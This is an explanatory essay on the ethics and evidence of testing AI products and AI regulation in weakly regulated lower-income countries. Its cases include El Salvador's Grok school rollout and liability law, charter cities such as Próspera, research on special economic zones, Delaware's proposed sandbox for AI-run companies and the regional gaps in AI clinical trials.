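# Testing AI governance in weakly regulated lower-income countries: the ethics and the evidence

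## What is being tested, where, and under what rules

In December 2025 the American company xAI and the government of El Salvador announced that they would put xAI's chatbot Grok into more than 5,000 public schools over two years, as a personal tutor for over a million pupils. President Nayib Bukele called his country "a testbed for innovation" in the announcement (xAI, 2025).

A pilot is a limited first use of a rule or a system, meant to inform a decision about wider use. Governments, companies and researchers now run many pilots involving AI, a good number of them in lower-income countries where the law on AI is missing, unenforced or contains exceptions. The sponsor of a pilot is the company, funder, state or research body that starts it and sets its terms. The host population is everyone the pilot affects, whether or not they signed up. People disagree about whether sponsors are justified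 in running pilots in such countries, and the disagreement is partly about values and partly about what happened in past pilots.

The Salvadoran schools programme stretches the definition a little because it covers the whole country. The limited first use is El Salvador, and the wider use is abroad, since xAI promises that the work will produce methods, datasets and frameworks for classrooms around the world.

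### Rules, governments and products

A trial of AI rules tests a law or a regulatory scheme. In February 2025, the Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador passed the *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025), which created a national AI agency and a register of AI projects, and shields those who register from some kinds of legal liability. The government is betting that light rules will attract developers without doing the public much harm. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) reports that Stacy Herbert, who directs the country's National Bitcoin Office, has called El Salvador "the World's AI Sandbox". The law only loosely fits that term, because in a regulatory sandbox a regulator lets chosen firms test products under relaxed rules, with supervision and a time limit. The Salvadoran law protects anyone who registers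 and complies, and it establishes the agency indefinitely.

Governments also test AI in their own decision-making. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a statistical model that estimates which children are at risk in one Latin American country, left unnamed for confidentiality. The model uses records that the state already holds on families. Its dataset covers 3.9 million children and has 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including criminal and education records. Each month the model produces priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities and suggests alerts for roughly the top five per cent.

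The most familiar trials are those of AI products in places where few rules apply. *AI Doesn't Need Perfect Classrooms* (Chukura, 2026) describes Rori, an AI maths tutor tested in a randomised trial in eleven schools in Ghana. Such tools can run over WhatsApp on a ten-dollar phone. A maths tutor on a messaging app can generally be sold without a licence, unlike a new medicine, which needs one almost everywhere.

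One project can belong to all of these categories. DoctorSV is a Salvadoran telemedicine app whose AI assistant is supposed to order laboratory tests based on a patient's questionnaire and then send a diagnostic classification to a doctor. Google supported its launch, the state runs it as part of public health care, and El Salvador is promoting its AI rules as a model. Rafael Aguirre, the secretary of a doctors' union, complained that the app had turned the country into a "testing lab", as Bitcoin had before.

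The categories still matter, mostly because they differ in how easily people can opt out. A pupil can ignore a chatbot until the school builds its lessons around it, but a family cannot opt out of a risk score that the state computes from government records. A change in liability law affects even people who have never knowingly used an AI system.

### What "weakly regulated" can mean

Some places have no law on AI yet. *Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) collected 572 regulatory instruments on AI from Latin America and the Caribbean, most of them national bills still pending. Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a national AI charter in November 2026, but *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as a framework of ethical principles, which do not ordinarily give an injured person grounds to sue. Other laws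 still apply, including those against fraud, and a medical or data-protection statute may well cover an AI system without naming it. Where there is a real gap, though, nobody with public authority has decided how much risk is acceptable. The sponsor decides instead and has a stake in the answer, so compliance with local law is not a meaningful defence.

Elsewhere the law exists and nobody applies it. In Buenos Aires, the law restricted the city's face-recognition system to a list of fugitives. Technical examinations that a court ordered in 2022 documented queries on more than 15,000 people who were not on that list, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional. The breach came to light because two civil-society organisations, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge. Residents had a legal right and reason to rely on it. A sponsor who profits from lax enforcement in such a case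 therefore takes part in something the host country already defines as wrong, and cannot defend this by saying that local norms are different.

Distance also makes enforcement harder. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) point out in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that people who take a complaint to a multinational often reach a regional office that handles sales and operations, while the staff responsible for algorithmic harm work at headquarters, often in the United States. Countries that lack relevant laws also tend to lack enforcement. The digital-rights group EFF (2024) found Latin American states using automated systems in policing and welfare without enough legal safeguards, institutional capacity or public oversight.

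El Salvador and Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras with its own civil rules, are both cases of law suspended by design. Under the Salvadoran statute, registered parties bear no liability for research, experiments or sandbox tests, even for unintended consequences and errors, provided that they do not deploy the system commercially or interfere directly with the rights of its users. The proviso does not mention bystanders. The legislature chose to move the risk from the developer to whoever gets hurt. This raises the questions of whether lawmakers had the authority to do so, and whether they treated the people who lost a legal claim fairly, by giving them a say in the matter or something in return.

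A suspension of this kind need not be total. The agency's implementing rules, the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la inteligencia artificial y tecnologías* (2025), require operators to register systems that play the controlling part in decisions about diagnosis, credit, government benefits, hiring without meaningful human oversight, or school admission and grading at scale, as well as systems that identify people in public by their faces or bodies. A classroom tutor that only explains fractions would apparently not have to be registered. Operators who must register also have to assess their system's likely effects, test it for bias and show that they comply, either with a certificate from an outside body that the agency recognises or by joining a sandbox that the agency supervises. The agency checks that controls exist but does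 not carry out a detailed technical review. It cannot demand source code, model weights or raw training data, or force outside audits of them, but it can ask for performance figures and statistical summaries.

Countries in the "Global South", common shorthand for Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, differ widely in their capacity to regulate. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) groups them by capability, including regulatory capacity, and by what their governments want from AI. Most members of the African Union put development first. The Southeast Asian states of ASEAN try to balance outside rules against their own needs. India, Brazil and two rich countries, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, are influential enough to pursue technological and regulatory autonomy. Pacific island and Caribbean states rely on frameworks that regional and multilateral bodies provide.

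The differences are large even within one region. Brazil alone accounts for 203 of the 572 instruments that Gutiérrez and colleagues collected. However, neither bills nor money guarantee the capacity to regulate. Brazil's national AI plan commits about 4.25 billion dollars through 2028, but less than half of one per cent of that goes to oversight and governance. A claim that a setting is weakly regulated therefore needs evidence about that country and sector, which a label covering most of humanity cannot provide.

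### The controls on research, and how pilots escape them

Doctors and scientists who experiment on people work under controls developed after the Second World War, largely in response to abuses in medical research. Three of these controls come up often in arguments about AI pilots.

One protection is informed consent. Researchers explain in plain language what will happen, the risks and the alternatives, and the person may refuse, or leave later, without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to. For a child, a parent consents, and the child must also agree if old enough. Another protection is review by an ethics committee that is independent of the researchers. Before work starts, the committee reads the plan and weighs the danger to participants against what researchers could learn. It can demand changes or refuse permission.

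The comparison group is made up of people who are as similar as possible to the participants but go without what is being tested. If marks rise after a tutoring app arrives, the cause may be the app, but it may also be a new teacher or the children getting older. Assigning pupils or schools by lot makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. This does not protect participants directly, but it makes it more likely that somebody learns something from the risk they took. Whitehead (2026), in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, reports on a pilot of AI fever surveillance in four Ugandan districts. The system largely agreed with the judgments of Village Health Teams, the community workers who see patients first. That is useful to know, but agreement cannot show whether people with fevers do better with the system than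 without it.

*Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026), a proposal for teaching AI ethics in African schools, describes a full set of ethical safeguards. The researchers intend to obtain approval from each participating institution and from national education authorities, consent from parents, assent from pupils and agreement from school leaders. An African-led ethics board would oversee the whole programme.

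A company that launches a chatbot, or a legislature that passes a statute, usually does none of this and usually breaks no rule by leaving it out. Universities, hospitals, funders and journals apply these controls to research, which regulations typically define as systematic work meant to produce general knowledge. A launch counts as commerce, and the user's click on the terms of service replaces informed consent. Passing a law counts as politics, so a vote by elected representatives replaces individual consent, and the law binds even people who opposed it. Because launches and laws tend to reach everyone at once, there is no comparison group unless somebody plans for one.

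There are decent reasons for the exemption. A state could not govern if it needed every citizen's consent, and requiring committee review of every update would stop most software development. These reasons are weaker when the sponsor openly aims to learn from the people affected. In its announcement, xAI says the project will yield lessons for classrooms worldwide, but it mentions no parental consent, ethics review or comparison group of schools without Grok. The Salvadoran authorities may have arranged some of this separately. A university team with the same aim and the same pupils would normally have needed parental consent and ethics review before the first lesson.

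The Salvadoran statute borrows from research ethics, listing informed consent among its principles. Where AI decides on someone's access to rights or services, or has a commercial use, the user must receive notice of its role, an explanation and a chance to contest the decision before a competent human. Most of these protections come after the decision, so they do not offer a chance to refuse. They also assume that people understand what they are told. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on AI diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, leaves to future research the question of how well patients understand when such an agent is making decisions about them.

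A small controlled trial is meant to catch errors before they affect everyone, and an Indian case suggests what can happen when that stage is skipped. Anthony and colleagues report that a tool for detecting welfare fraud removed 1.9 million claimants from the rolls. A later re-examination of 200,000 of them found about 15,000 wrongful removals. Frontline officials had trusted the algorithm over the documents that claimants brought to prove their eligibility.

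### How often anyone checks

Systems that went through no review at the start seldom face an inspection later. In their July 2026 study for Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, Galdon Clavell and Magaard report 234 known public-sector algorithms in Latin America. They found fewer than twenty independent audits or assessments of working systems published in ten years across Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa, and South and Southeast Asia combined. They found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

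They define an audit as a structured, independent examination of the training data, behaviour or effects of one particular system that is in use or nearly in use, with documented findings. They include second-party audits, done by outsiders commissioned by someone with a stake in the system, and third-party audits, done by auditors with no such tie. They exclude journalism, advocacy, policy surveys and reviews of a whole country's readiness for AI. Their total drops to between ten and fifteen under the strictest definition.

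The number is rough. The paper gives no search procedure or numbered list, and three of its cases are academic audits of commercial face- and speech-recognition services in India, not of government systems. The total also depends on how one counts lighter assessments. GobLab, a unit at a Chilean university, has published summaries of more than a dozen, and Eticas itself carried out thirteen in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region but published mainly the method. Counting each of these separately brings the total above twenty-five before any full audits are included.

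The figure for algorithms, from Smart's *Algorithmic Discrimination in Latin American Welfare States* (2024), is off in the other direction because it is out of date. Using their own definitions, Gutiérrez and colleagues had recorded 772 public-sector AI systems in the region by mid-2025, 13% of them in a pilot phase and 54% handling personal data. By March 2026, a year after its launch, the same project at the Universidad de los Andes had documented more than 1,000. These counts cannot be used to calculate an audit rate, because the systems are Latin American and the audits come from several regions. But even if the true number of audits were five times the Eticas figure, they could still cover fewer than one in ten of the systems now on record in Latin America alone.

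The two authors also have an interest in finding a shortage of audits. Eticas has a commercial arm that sells them, Galdon Clavell presides over an international association of algorithmic auditors, and the paper urges funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. They disclose these ties, and a critic who knows of audits the paper missed can refute the count by naming them. Gutiérrez and colleagues, who don't sell audits, provide some support for the finding. They looked at 400 automated decision systems in Colombia's public sector and found public information on results for only 23%.

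Checking can be weak in richer countries too. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered published one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the difference is that richer countries have other layers of scrutiny when an audit is missing, while the Global South has few.

### Where the arguments part

Advocates of charter cities, new cities with their own legal and administrative rules, argue that the world has too few places to try out better institutions, and that willing residents should be free to live under new ones. Others defend pilots on the narrower ground that a system meant for Ghanaian pupils or Ugandan patients has to be tested with them, because a test in California is not an adequate substitute. Critics call many such pilots extractive, meaning that the data, knowledge and profit go mainly to the sponsor while the host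 population bears the risk. People between these positions would allow a pilot only if its sponsor first accepted binding conditions, such as outside review and a way to stop the pilot.

They disagree about five questions. Did whoever authorised the pilot have the legal power to do so? Who, if anyone, can consent on behalf of a whole city or an indigenous community? Can anybody measure what a city-wide system does, and end it if it fails? Are the participants better off as a result? Does a result from one place hold in another?

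## The case for new jurisdictions as laboratories for rules

Advocates of charter cities believe that many countries stay poor because of bad rules, and that reform usually fails because the people who benefit from the old rules can block it. They propose leaving those rules in place and starting a new city with different ones, where people can choose to move. Other governments could then copy whatever works. *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* (2010), by the economist Paul Romer, gives one of the best-known versions of the argument.

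### Romer's proposal

Romer divides useful ideas into technologies, which are ideas about arranging physical objects, and rules, which are ideas about how people deal with one another. People can copy both, but they copy rules more slowly. In his example of fishing, open access to the water did little harm when people caught fish by hand, but nets made it possible to empty a fishery. Regulators tried shorter seasons, which only made everyone fish faster, and several fisheries collapsed before anyone devised tradable quotas. A quota gives its owner a share of the total catch, and so a reason to keep the stock healthy. Political opposition still keeps quotas out of many fisheries.

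Romer calls the procedures by which a society changes its rules, such as voting or decree, "meta-rules". Stockholm used a less common one when it charged drivers to enter the city centre at busy times for a seven-month trial and then held a vote. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but 52% voted to keep it. Romer admires the method but points out how close the vote was. He wants to add another procedure, in which a government picks an almost uninhabited piece of land, writes new rules for it and lets willing people move in, so that leaders need neither coercion nor a consensus. He has in mind coastal sites with room for about ten million people each.

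One of Romer's options for running such a city is a manager with wide powers who answers to the host country's elected leaders, much as a central banker does. Another is a partnership with a foreign government, like Britain's administration of Hong Kong, but the host would enter into it voluntarily. Advocates call this partner the guarantor country, and Canada is a common example. The guarantor is meant to provide credibility, because roads and power stations take decades to pay for themselves and investors may not trust a government that could change the terms after the next election.

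Relying on a guarantor also creates problems. Devpolicy's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019) asks who would police the shantytowns that might grow up around a successful city's borders. The host might lack the money, and the guarantor would govern from far away.

### From guarantor to private operator

The Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that Mark Lutter founded in 2017, kept the idea of a new city but dropped the guarantor. Mason and Lutter (2020), in *Introduction to Charter Cities*, call the guarantor neither desirable nor politically feasible. They propose instead that a private developer partner with the host country, which keeps sovereignty and ideally hands over control of everything except criminal law, the constitution and international treaties. They want the city built on undeveloped land because nobody there has existing privileges to defend, and elites in older cities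 have less reason to object if they keep their own.

In theory, a developer that owns the land has a reason to govern well, because rents rise when people want to live and work in the city. Lutter describes real estate as a way for developers to capture the benefits of better government in *Charter Cities Aren’t Necessarily Last Resorts* (Cato Unbound, 2018). This incentive is reasonable but limited. Land prices reflect what paying tenants want, so a developer has much less reason to care about harm to neighbours who will never rent there.

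Private zones depart further from Romer's plan. Fortune (2022) describes the Honduran zones known as ZEDEs as independently governed by corporations, and the founder of Próspera, the best known of them, writes that a single company built and runs the jurisdiction. That company does the job Romer gave to an accountable official or a foreign state. The zones are also much smaller. Próspera had 58 acres in 2021, while the Institute's suggested minimum for a charter city is ten square kilometres, or roughly 2,500 acres. Governments can test company law in a place that small, but they will learn little about how a new labour or housing law works across a city.

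### Applying the argument to AI

AI seems to suit this argument well because the technology changes within months, while legislatures often take years to act. Some basic legal questions have also hardly come up in practice, such as who pays when an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) breaks a contract, or whether an agent may run a company with no human manager. A small zone could adopt an answer, watch what happens and repeal it if it goes badly, whereas a mistake in a national law affects a whole country. Companies have legal personality, meaning they can own property, make contracts and be sued, and Próspera already advertises a route to it for AI agents, starting with company formation.

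The case for testing AI rules in new jurisdictions rests on the weaker of two arguments. Lutter, in *Local Governments Are Changing the World* (2018), distinguishes new jurisdictions that import institutions from elsewhere from those that experiment with new ones. Romer mostly argues for importing. He wants poor countries to adopt rules that are "already known to work much better", and the officials who brought market rules to Shenzhen, in southern China, could see the results next door in Hong Kong. No country has decades of experience with companies run by AI agents, so people who move to a zone that permits such companies are getting an untested rule. The benefit they can expect is less certain, and more of the value lies in what outsiders learn.

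The operator of a small zone can repeal one of its own rules fairly easily, but it is much harder for the host country to end the zone, because investors insist on protection against that. Advocates told Schukraft and Bernard, who assessed charter cities for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2021, that international law could keep the risk of confiscation low, since a developer could pursue the country's assets abroad. The same protection makes it expensive for an elected government to stop an experiment that its voters have turned against. A fixed end date would help, but a developer who needs twenty years to recover the cost of a power station won't accept an early one.

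### Madagascar and Shenzhen

Romer took his proposal to Madagascar in 2008, and by the end of the year President Marc Ravalomanana had agreed to two charter cities. The government also planned to lease a tract the size of Connecticut to the South Korean company Daewoo for 99 years. Protests over the lease became riots, and guards fired on marchers outside the presidential palace, killing 28 people. Ravalomanana lost power early in 2009, and the new government denounced Romer's project as treason.

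Nobody built anything in Madagascar, so the case offers no evidence about whether the new rules would have worked. It does count against the idea that empty land lets reformers avoid politics. The protesters were angry about Daewoo, not Romer, but his plan to put foreigners in charge of national territory was unlikely to survive that dispute, and it depended on one president staying in office. Romer's next attempt, in Honduras, ended when he left the project in 2012.

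Shenzhen is the precedent advocates cite most. In 1980 China made it one of its first four special economic zones, where businesses face lighter regulation or lower taxes than elsewhere in the country. Accounts of its population at the time range from 30,000 to about 100,000, and it now has around 20 million people. Income per head rose from about $122 to more than $13,000 by 2008.

The zone covered over 320 square kilometres, and local officials had a great deal of freedom. They created China's first commercial land market, introduced its first labour-market reforms, admitted foreign banks in 1982 and opened a stock exchange in 1987. Mason and Lutter describe how officials developed labour law there by trial and error, and how the results then informed national reforms. Within four years of the zone's creation, the national government was extending similar policies to fourteen coastal cities,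 which is how supporters of laboratory jurisdictions intend them to work.

It is harder to say how much of the growth came from the rules. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, which supplied investment and know-how, and foreign companies badly wanted access to the Chinese market. The geographer Sarah Moser, replying to Lutter, called the use of China as a model "cherry picking of the highest order". The Charter Cities Institute concedes that China was more economically repressive than most low-income countries are today and had forcibly held back the growth of cities, leaving a lot of pent-up demand. Lutter himself wrote that no other country had sustained growth through special economic zones, with the possible exception of Dubai.

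Shenzhen's experiments could also become national policy, because its administrators answered to a Chinese government that wanted reforms and could spread them. A private zone with a hostile host government has no such route to national policy. Even a friendly host may learn little, as Schukraft and Bernard point out, because a leader who agrees to a free-market city presumably believes in free markets already.

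### How ordinary zones have performed

Shenzhen is only one of thousands of zones. Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Toward economically dynamic special economic zones in emerging countries*, studied 346 zones in 22 countries, nearly all in the developing world. Few zones publish reliable economic figures, so they compared satellite readings of light at night from 2007 and 2012. Where they could check, brighter zones had more firms and more workers.

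The typical zone grew slightly slower than its country, with a median ratio of zone growth to national growth of 0.95. Sixty-five zones grew clearly faster, with a ratio above 1.1, and about a quarter grew clearly slower. Growth tended to slow as zones aged. Larger zones did better, as did zones near the country's biggest city and those in countries that already had industry.

The features a reformer can design mattered much less. Frick and colleagues found no reliable link between zone growth and one-stop offices for permits, independent regulators or private operators. National rule of law made no detectable difference either. Corporate tax breaks were associated with slower growth in the poorest countries. High-technology zones tended to grow more slowly than zones with simpler manufacturing, but this result is fairly weak, and the satellite data used to measure growth cannot show whether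 a factory has switched from making shirts to making circuit boards.

If researchers cannot tell from 346 zones which rules help, they probably won't learn it from one. But the study is limited because governments do not choose sites at random and the data show only whether a permit office exists, not whether it works. The sample also excludes zones larger than 1,000 hectares (ten square kilometres), the minimum size in the Institute's definition of a charter city. Shenzhen was more than thirty times that size. The results are therefore a better guide to the small technology zones that companies are now planning than to full cities.

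Alsharif and Brenner (2026), in *Special economic zones and innovation in developing and emerging economies*, reach a more favourable result using patents. They matched 28 cities that had a zone with 28 similar cities in the same countries that had none, and used patent counts from 1980 to 2021. Their method, called difference-in-differences, works like this:

Effect of the zone = (change in patents in the city with a zone) − (change in patents in the city without one)

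Subtracting the change in a city without a zone from the change in a city with one removes the effects of anything that happened to both, such as a national boom. This gives the right answer only if the two cities would have changed by the same amount without the zone, and the researchers judged the cities' starting economic conditions partly from historical accounts. They found that zones increased patenting, especially in high-technology industries.

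This finding does not contradict the satellite study, because a zone can attract inventors without growing faster than its country. But it may not apply in places with the weakest institutions, since Alsharif and Brenner left out countries with very few patents or long periods of instability. Many zones also reward firms for applying for patents, so some of the increase may reflect extra applications rather than more invention.

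Evidence from Africa is mixed. *Reassessing the Role of Special Economic Zones in Africa* (Azuelos, Gourdon and colleagues, 2025) found that households near zones had gained wealth and had better housing and services, with the gains widely spread. Job creation varied by sector and by how the zone was set up, particularly for women. These are correlations, and governments may have put zones in places that were already improving.

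The laboratory argument depends on how often other governments adopt a rule because a zone has tried it, but all three studies instead measure growth, patents or household welfare.

### The dispute over cost-effectiveness

Jeffrey Mason's 2019 paper for the Charter Cities Institute, *The Case for Charter Cities Within the Effective Altruist Framework*, estimates the value of promoting charter cities and compares it with that of the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. It estimates that charter cities fall just below the lower end of GiveWell's top charities under pessimistic assumptions, but are more than 40 times as effective under optimistic ones.

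The range is so wide because small differences in growth compound. Mason assumes that the host country's economy grows by 4% a year and that, after a delay of some years, the city's grows 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points faster. Without the delay, a 1.5-point advantage would make the city's residents about twice as rich after fifty years as they would otherwise have been, and a half-point advantage would make them about 27% richer.

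Schukraft and Bernard assume a median advantage of zero, with a small chance of a large one. They took that median from a World Bank report on the same 346 zones that Frick and colleagues studied, so their pessimism is not independent evidence. They estimate that, over fifty years, charter cities would return 127 times the money spent on promoting them, compared with the roughly 1,000 times they expect from GiveWell's charities. They put the chance of exceeding the charities' return at 5% and the chance of a negative return at 40–50%. Most of the expected value therefore comes from a few very successful cities. They count only the cost of a nonprofit's work promoting the idea, not the hundreds of millions of dollars or more that governments and developers would spend on construction.

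The Institute answers that ordinary zones are the wrong comparison. Mason and Lutter had already argued that most zones are small, limited to one industry and unable to write their own laws, so Shenzhen resembles a charter city more than a typical zone does. In its reply to Rethink Priorities, the Institute adds that even a tenth of China's success would lift 80 million people out of poverty. The reply's writer personally estimates that 20–30% of that success could be repeated.

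The point about size is fair, and Schukraft and Bernard agree that someone should study large, autonomous zones separately. But advocates also cite successful zones as evidence for charter cities, so they cannot dismiss the average. The figure of 80 million is hard to defend because it attributes China's entire fall in poverty to zones, and most countries that might host a charter city have fewer than 80 million people.

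Neither model includes the value of experimenting with rules. Schukraft and Bernard think this could be the largest benefit but doubt that a city is a good way to get it. Negotiation would take years and construction perhaps a decade. Schukraft and Bernard would then want another decade of operation before judging the results. The few such cities would differ in too many ways for clean comparisons. Investors who are already taking a risk on a new city may also prefer familiar rules.

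That timetable nearly rules out using new cities to test AI rules. If a government approved a city today, the results would not arrive until the late 2040s, and they would be about rules written for the AI systems of the 2020s. A zone could get results much sooner by registering AI-run companies online, but it would hardly need a city to do that.

### What technology projects have built

Few projects with a technology focus have got far enough to test anything. In Zanzibar, a semi-autonomous part of Tanzania, the Mauritius-based company OurWorld is working with the government on a special economic zone called Cyber City. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Adherents Advance a Vision for City-Building in Zanzibar* (2026) reported in January that the site held only dirt and wild vegetation. The site covers 71 hectares, about a fourteenth of the Institute's minimum for a charter city. If Cyber City follows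 the pattern that Frick and colleagues found, its small size will be a disadvantage, and its technology focus may be too.

An earlier plan for floating settlements off French Polynesia, with their own economic rules, reached a memorandum of understanding with the government in 2017 but failed after the government turned against it. In 2020, the Institute was advising Enyimba, a Nigerian city that was supposed to house 1.5 million people. Enyimba had its own zone status, but it was still waiting for its regulations, and its main business was to be manufacturing and trade.

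This record shows that new jurisdictions are slow to reach the stage where anyone could tell whether their rules for AI are good or bad. That weakens the claim that they can keep pace with the technology better than legislatures do.

### Could a richer place run the same test?

Delaware, a small American state where many companies incorporate, has proposed testing AI-run companies under its existing institutions. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage day to day. The company could own property, take on debts, and sue or be sued. It would have one member, a person or an organisation, who must keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if they failed to fund it adequately or used it for fraud or a wilful violation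 of law.

These companies could operate only inside a regulatory sandbox. A committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide which ones to admit. Each company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is a test, when the test ends and how to complain. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. Consumer-protection and criminal law would apply in full, and banking would be off limits. The programme would end after 30 months unless legislators acted to continue it.

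Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are promoting their own plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, would sit on the admissions committee. They have promised safeguards but not yet put them in place. Even so, the proposal addresses much the same legal question as Próspera's offer to AI agents, and it comes with established courts and an end date.

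Other well-regulated places are running AI tests too, without needing a new city. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to have sandboxes, as IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025) notes. The Canton of Zurich's *Build & Share* describes a Swiss programme in which companies try out AI applications with public bodies under real conditions. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* (2026) proposes a register of AI agents, which would not need a new city either. The register would have three levels, and the highest would require a bond, which is money pledged in advance in case the agent fails to meet its obligations.

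Defenders of new jurisdictions can reply that sandboxes change too little. Delaware would test one kind of company and leave most other law in place. Mason and Lutter want to change courts, taxes, labour law and business registration together in a new city, because an established legislature would almost certainly refuse. Romer originally complained that existing political systems block even small improvements that economists understand well.

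That reply is good for someone who wants to test a whole legal system, but weak for a company that wants to know whether AI agents can safely run businesses, because Delaware's officials are offering to test that. Some of the extra freedom in a new zone is also freedom from rules that protect customers and bystanders, so keeping those rules is not obviously a drawback of testing in a richer place.

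Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that AI agents will trade somewhere regardless, and that without a careful legal home in the United States they will do so offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A zone's promoters could argue similarly that a zone with a registry and an arbitration centre is better than an anonymous server. But this only shows that a zone is better than no law at all, and gives no reason to prefer one to Delaware.

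The better reason to choose a poor country is that its people have more to gain. A fast-growing city with factories and decent housing would do far more for Malagasy migrants than for Delaware's residents, and Romer's proposal depends on that difference. This reason applies only if local people share in the growth. Schukraft and Bernard observe that if the main benefit is information, there is less reason to focus on developing countries. A register of AI-run companies could have owners and customers anywhere and employ hardly anyone nearby. A sponsor who sets one up in a poor country therefore has to explain what local people get in return for the risk.

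## The case for testing AI where it will be used

A second defence of pilots is that local people might get a product that works for them in return. This defence doesn't depend on building a new city or creating a special legal zone. AI products reach many countries where nobody has tested them, and people left out of the trials still bear the risk when the products arrive.

### Whom the trials leave out

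A hospital in Malawi might buy software for reading chest X-rays that its developer has tested only in Germany. Malawian patients are younger on average, have different diseases and may be X-rayed on older machines. If the software misses more cases there, ordinary patients will be the first to suffer, and the hospital may never find out because nobody is comparing results. A trial would expose fewer people, and someone would count the errors. Refusing the trial protects Malawians only if the hospital also refuses the software.

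The imbalance is easiest to measure in medicine, because researchers list their studies in public registries. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, found 8,532 registered clinical studies of AI. Africa accounted for 2.2% of them (roughly 190 studies), South America for 1.5% (130) and South Asia for 1.0% (85). Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people, and South Asia about a quarter. Western Europe, North America and East Asia together accounted for 81% of the studies.

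Rokach searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of clinical studies, for studies listed by the end of April 2026. The search used a broad set of keywords, including words such as "model" and "algorithm" that catch many studies unrelated to AI. Rokach therefore had a language model, Claude, estimate how likely each study was to involve AI, then included studies at 95% or above and excluded those at 20% or below. A second model, Gemini, assessed the rest, and cases where the models disagreed or were unsure went to manual review.

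The regional shares are more reliable than some of the other results because they come from the locations that researchers entered in the registry. The specialty results, by contrast, come from Claude's sorting of the studies, which put ear, nose and throat medicine far ahead of cancer, and that is hard to believe. A bigger problem for the regional shares is that they leave out studies listed only in the Indian, Brazilian, Chinese or African registries, so the South Asian share is probably too low. Still, four times that share would be only about 4% of the studies.

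Rokach argues that AI systems take on features of the health systems where developers build them, such as the scanners, the laboratory standards and the way doctors record diagnoses, and that they often perform worse elsewhere. The count records where studies happen, not how well the systems work, so it cannot demonstrate this, but it does show that a hospital in Lagos or Dhaka will seldom find a local study to consult. Adding studies of just any kind would not be enough, because Malawian doctors would need to know whether patients do better when doctors act on the software's advice. Of the studies in the registry, 38% only check a system against existing data, and another 21% run it silently without affecting anyone's care.

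The inclusion argument is strong when a product is already on sale or free to download, as chatbots are. It is weaker when a government could realistically keep the product out, and it does not support a company that tests a product in Malawi and sells it only in Germany. It also does not justify weak rules, because researchers can run a trial in Malawi with consent, an ethics committee and insurance for the participants. A sponsor who says that Malawians deserve to be included still has to explain why the test should escape the controls that a German one would face.

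Some sponsors would reply that strict rules drive trials away, so countries need light regulation to be included at all. That may be true in some countries, but Rokach's figures cannot show whether it is, because money, hospitals and trained researchers also influence where trials take place.

### Learning from one's own rules

Governments can learn from local tests too. Romer wanted poor countries to import rules that had worked elsewhere, and many are doing roughly that with AI. Kenya's 2026 AI bill borrows heavily from the European Union's AI Act, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026), and would set up an independent commissioner to enforce it. Copying saves drafting time and may help Kenyan firms that sell to Europe. But the European act dates only from 2024, so it has little track record, and it was written for regulators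 with far more money. Kenya might adopt it and find that the commissioner cannot enforce much of it, or that it misses the harms that are most common in Kenya. A small trial would reveal such problems more cheaply than a national law.

Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, argue that countries can often adapt policies from their peers more easily than policies from places with very different structures. Their farming example suggests that even borrowing from peers requires local adaptation. From the 1970s, Brazil shared techniques it had developed for its Cerrado savannah with Mozambique, Ghana, Senegal and others. Yields improved in some regions, but the methods sometimes contributed to soil degradation and water shortages. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then developed versions that used less water.

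Sharma and Munga also worry about dependence on foreign cloud services and AI models, which can raise costs and leave a country exposed to interruptions in supply. A foreign company that supplies the system, sets the terms of the trial and keeps the data can also decide what the host government learns. The sovereignty argument therefore supports pilots that the host designs and whose results it can use. It would support El Salvador's schools programme only if the government can see what xAI learns there and act on it. Even then, the residents who bear the risk may not benefit from the lessons.

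### How a regulatory sandbox works

Regulatory sandboxes are the most common way to combine local testing with supervision. Datasphere Initiative's *AI Sandboxes and the Private Sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, though the label is used loosely. Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* classifies 46 of them as regulatory and 15 as "operational", which mainly offer technical testing or access to infrastructure. A separate 2025 count, reported by the news site Khusoko, found 25 national sandboxes for data and AI in 15 African countries, with Rwanda among the early adopters.

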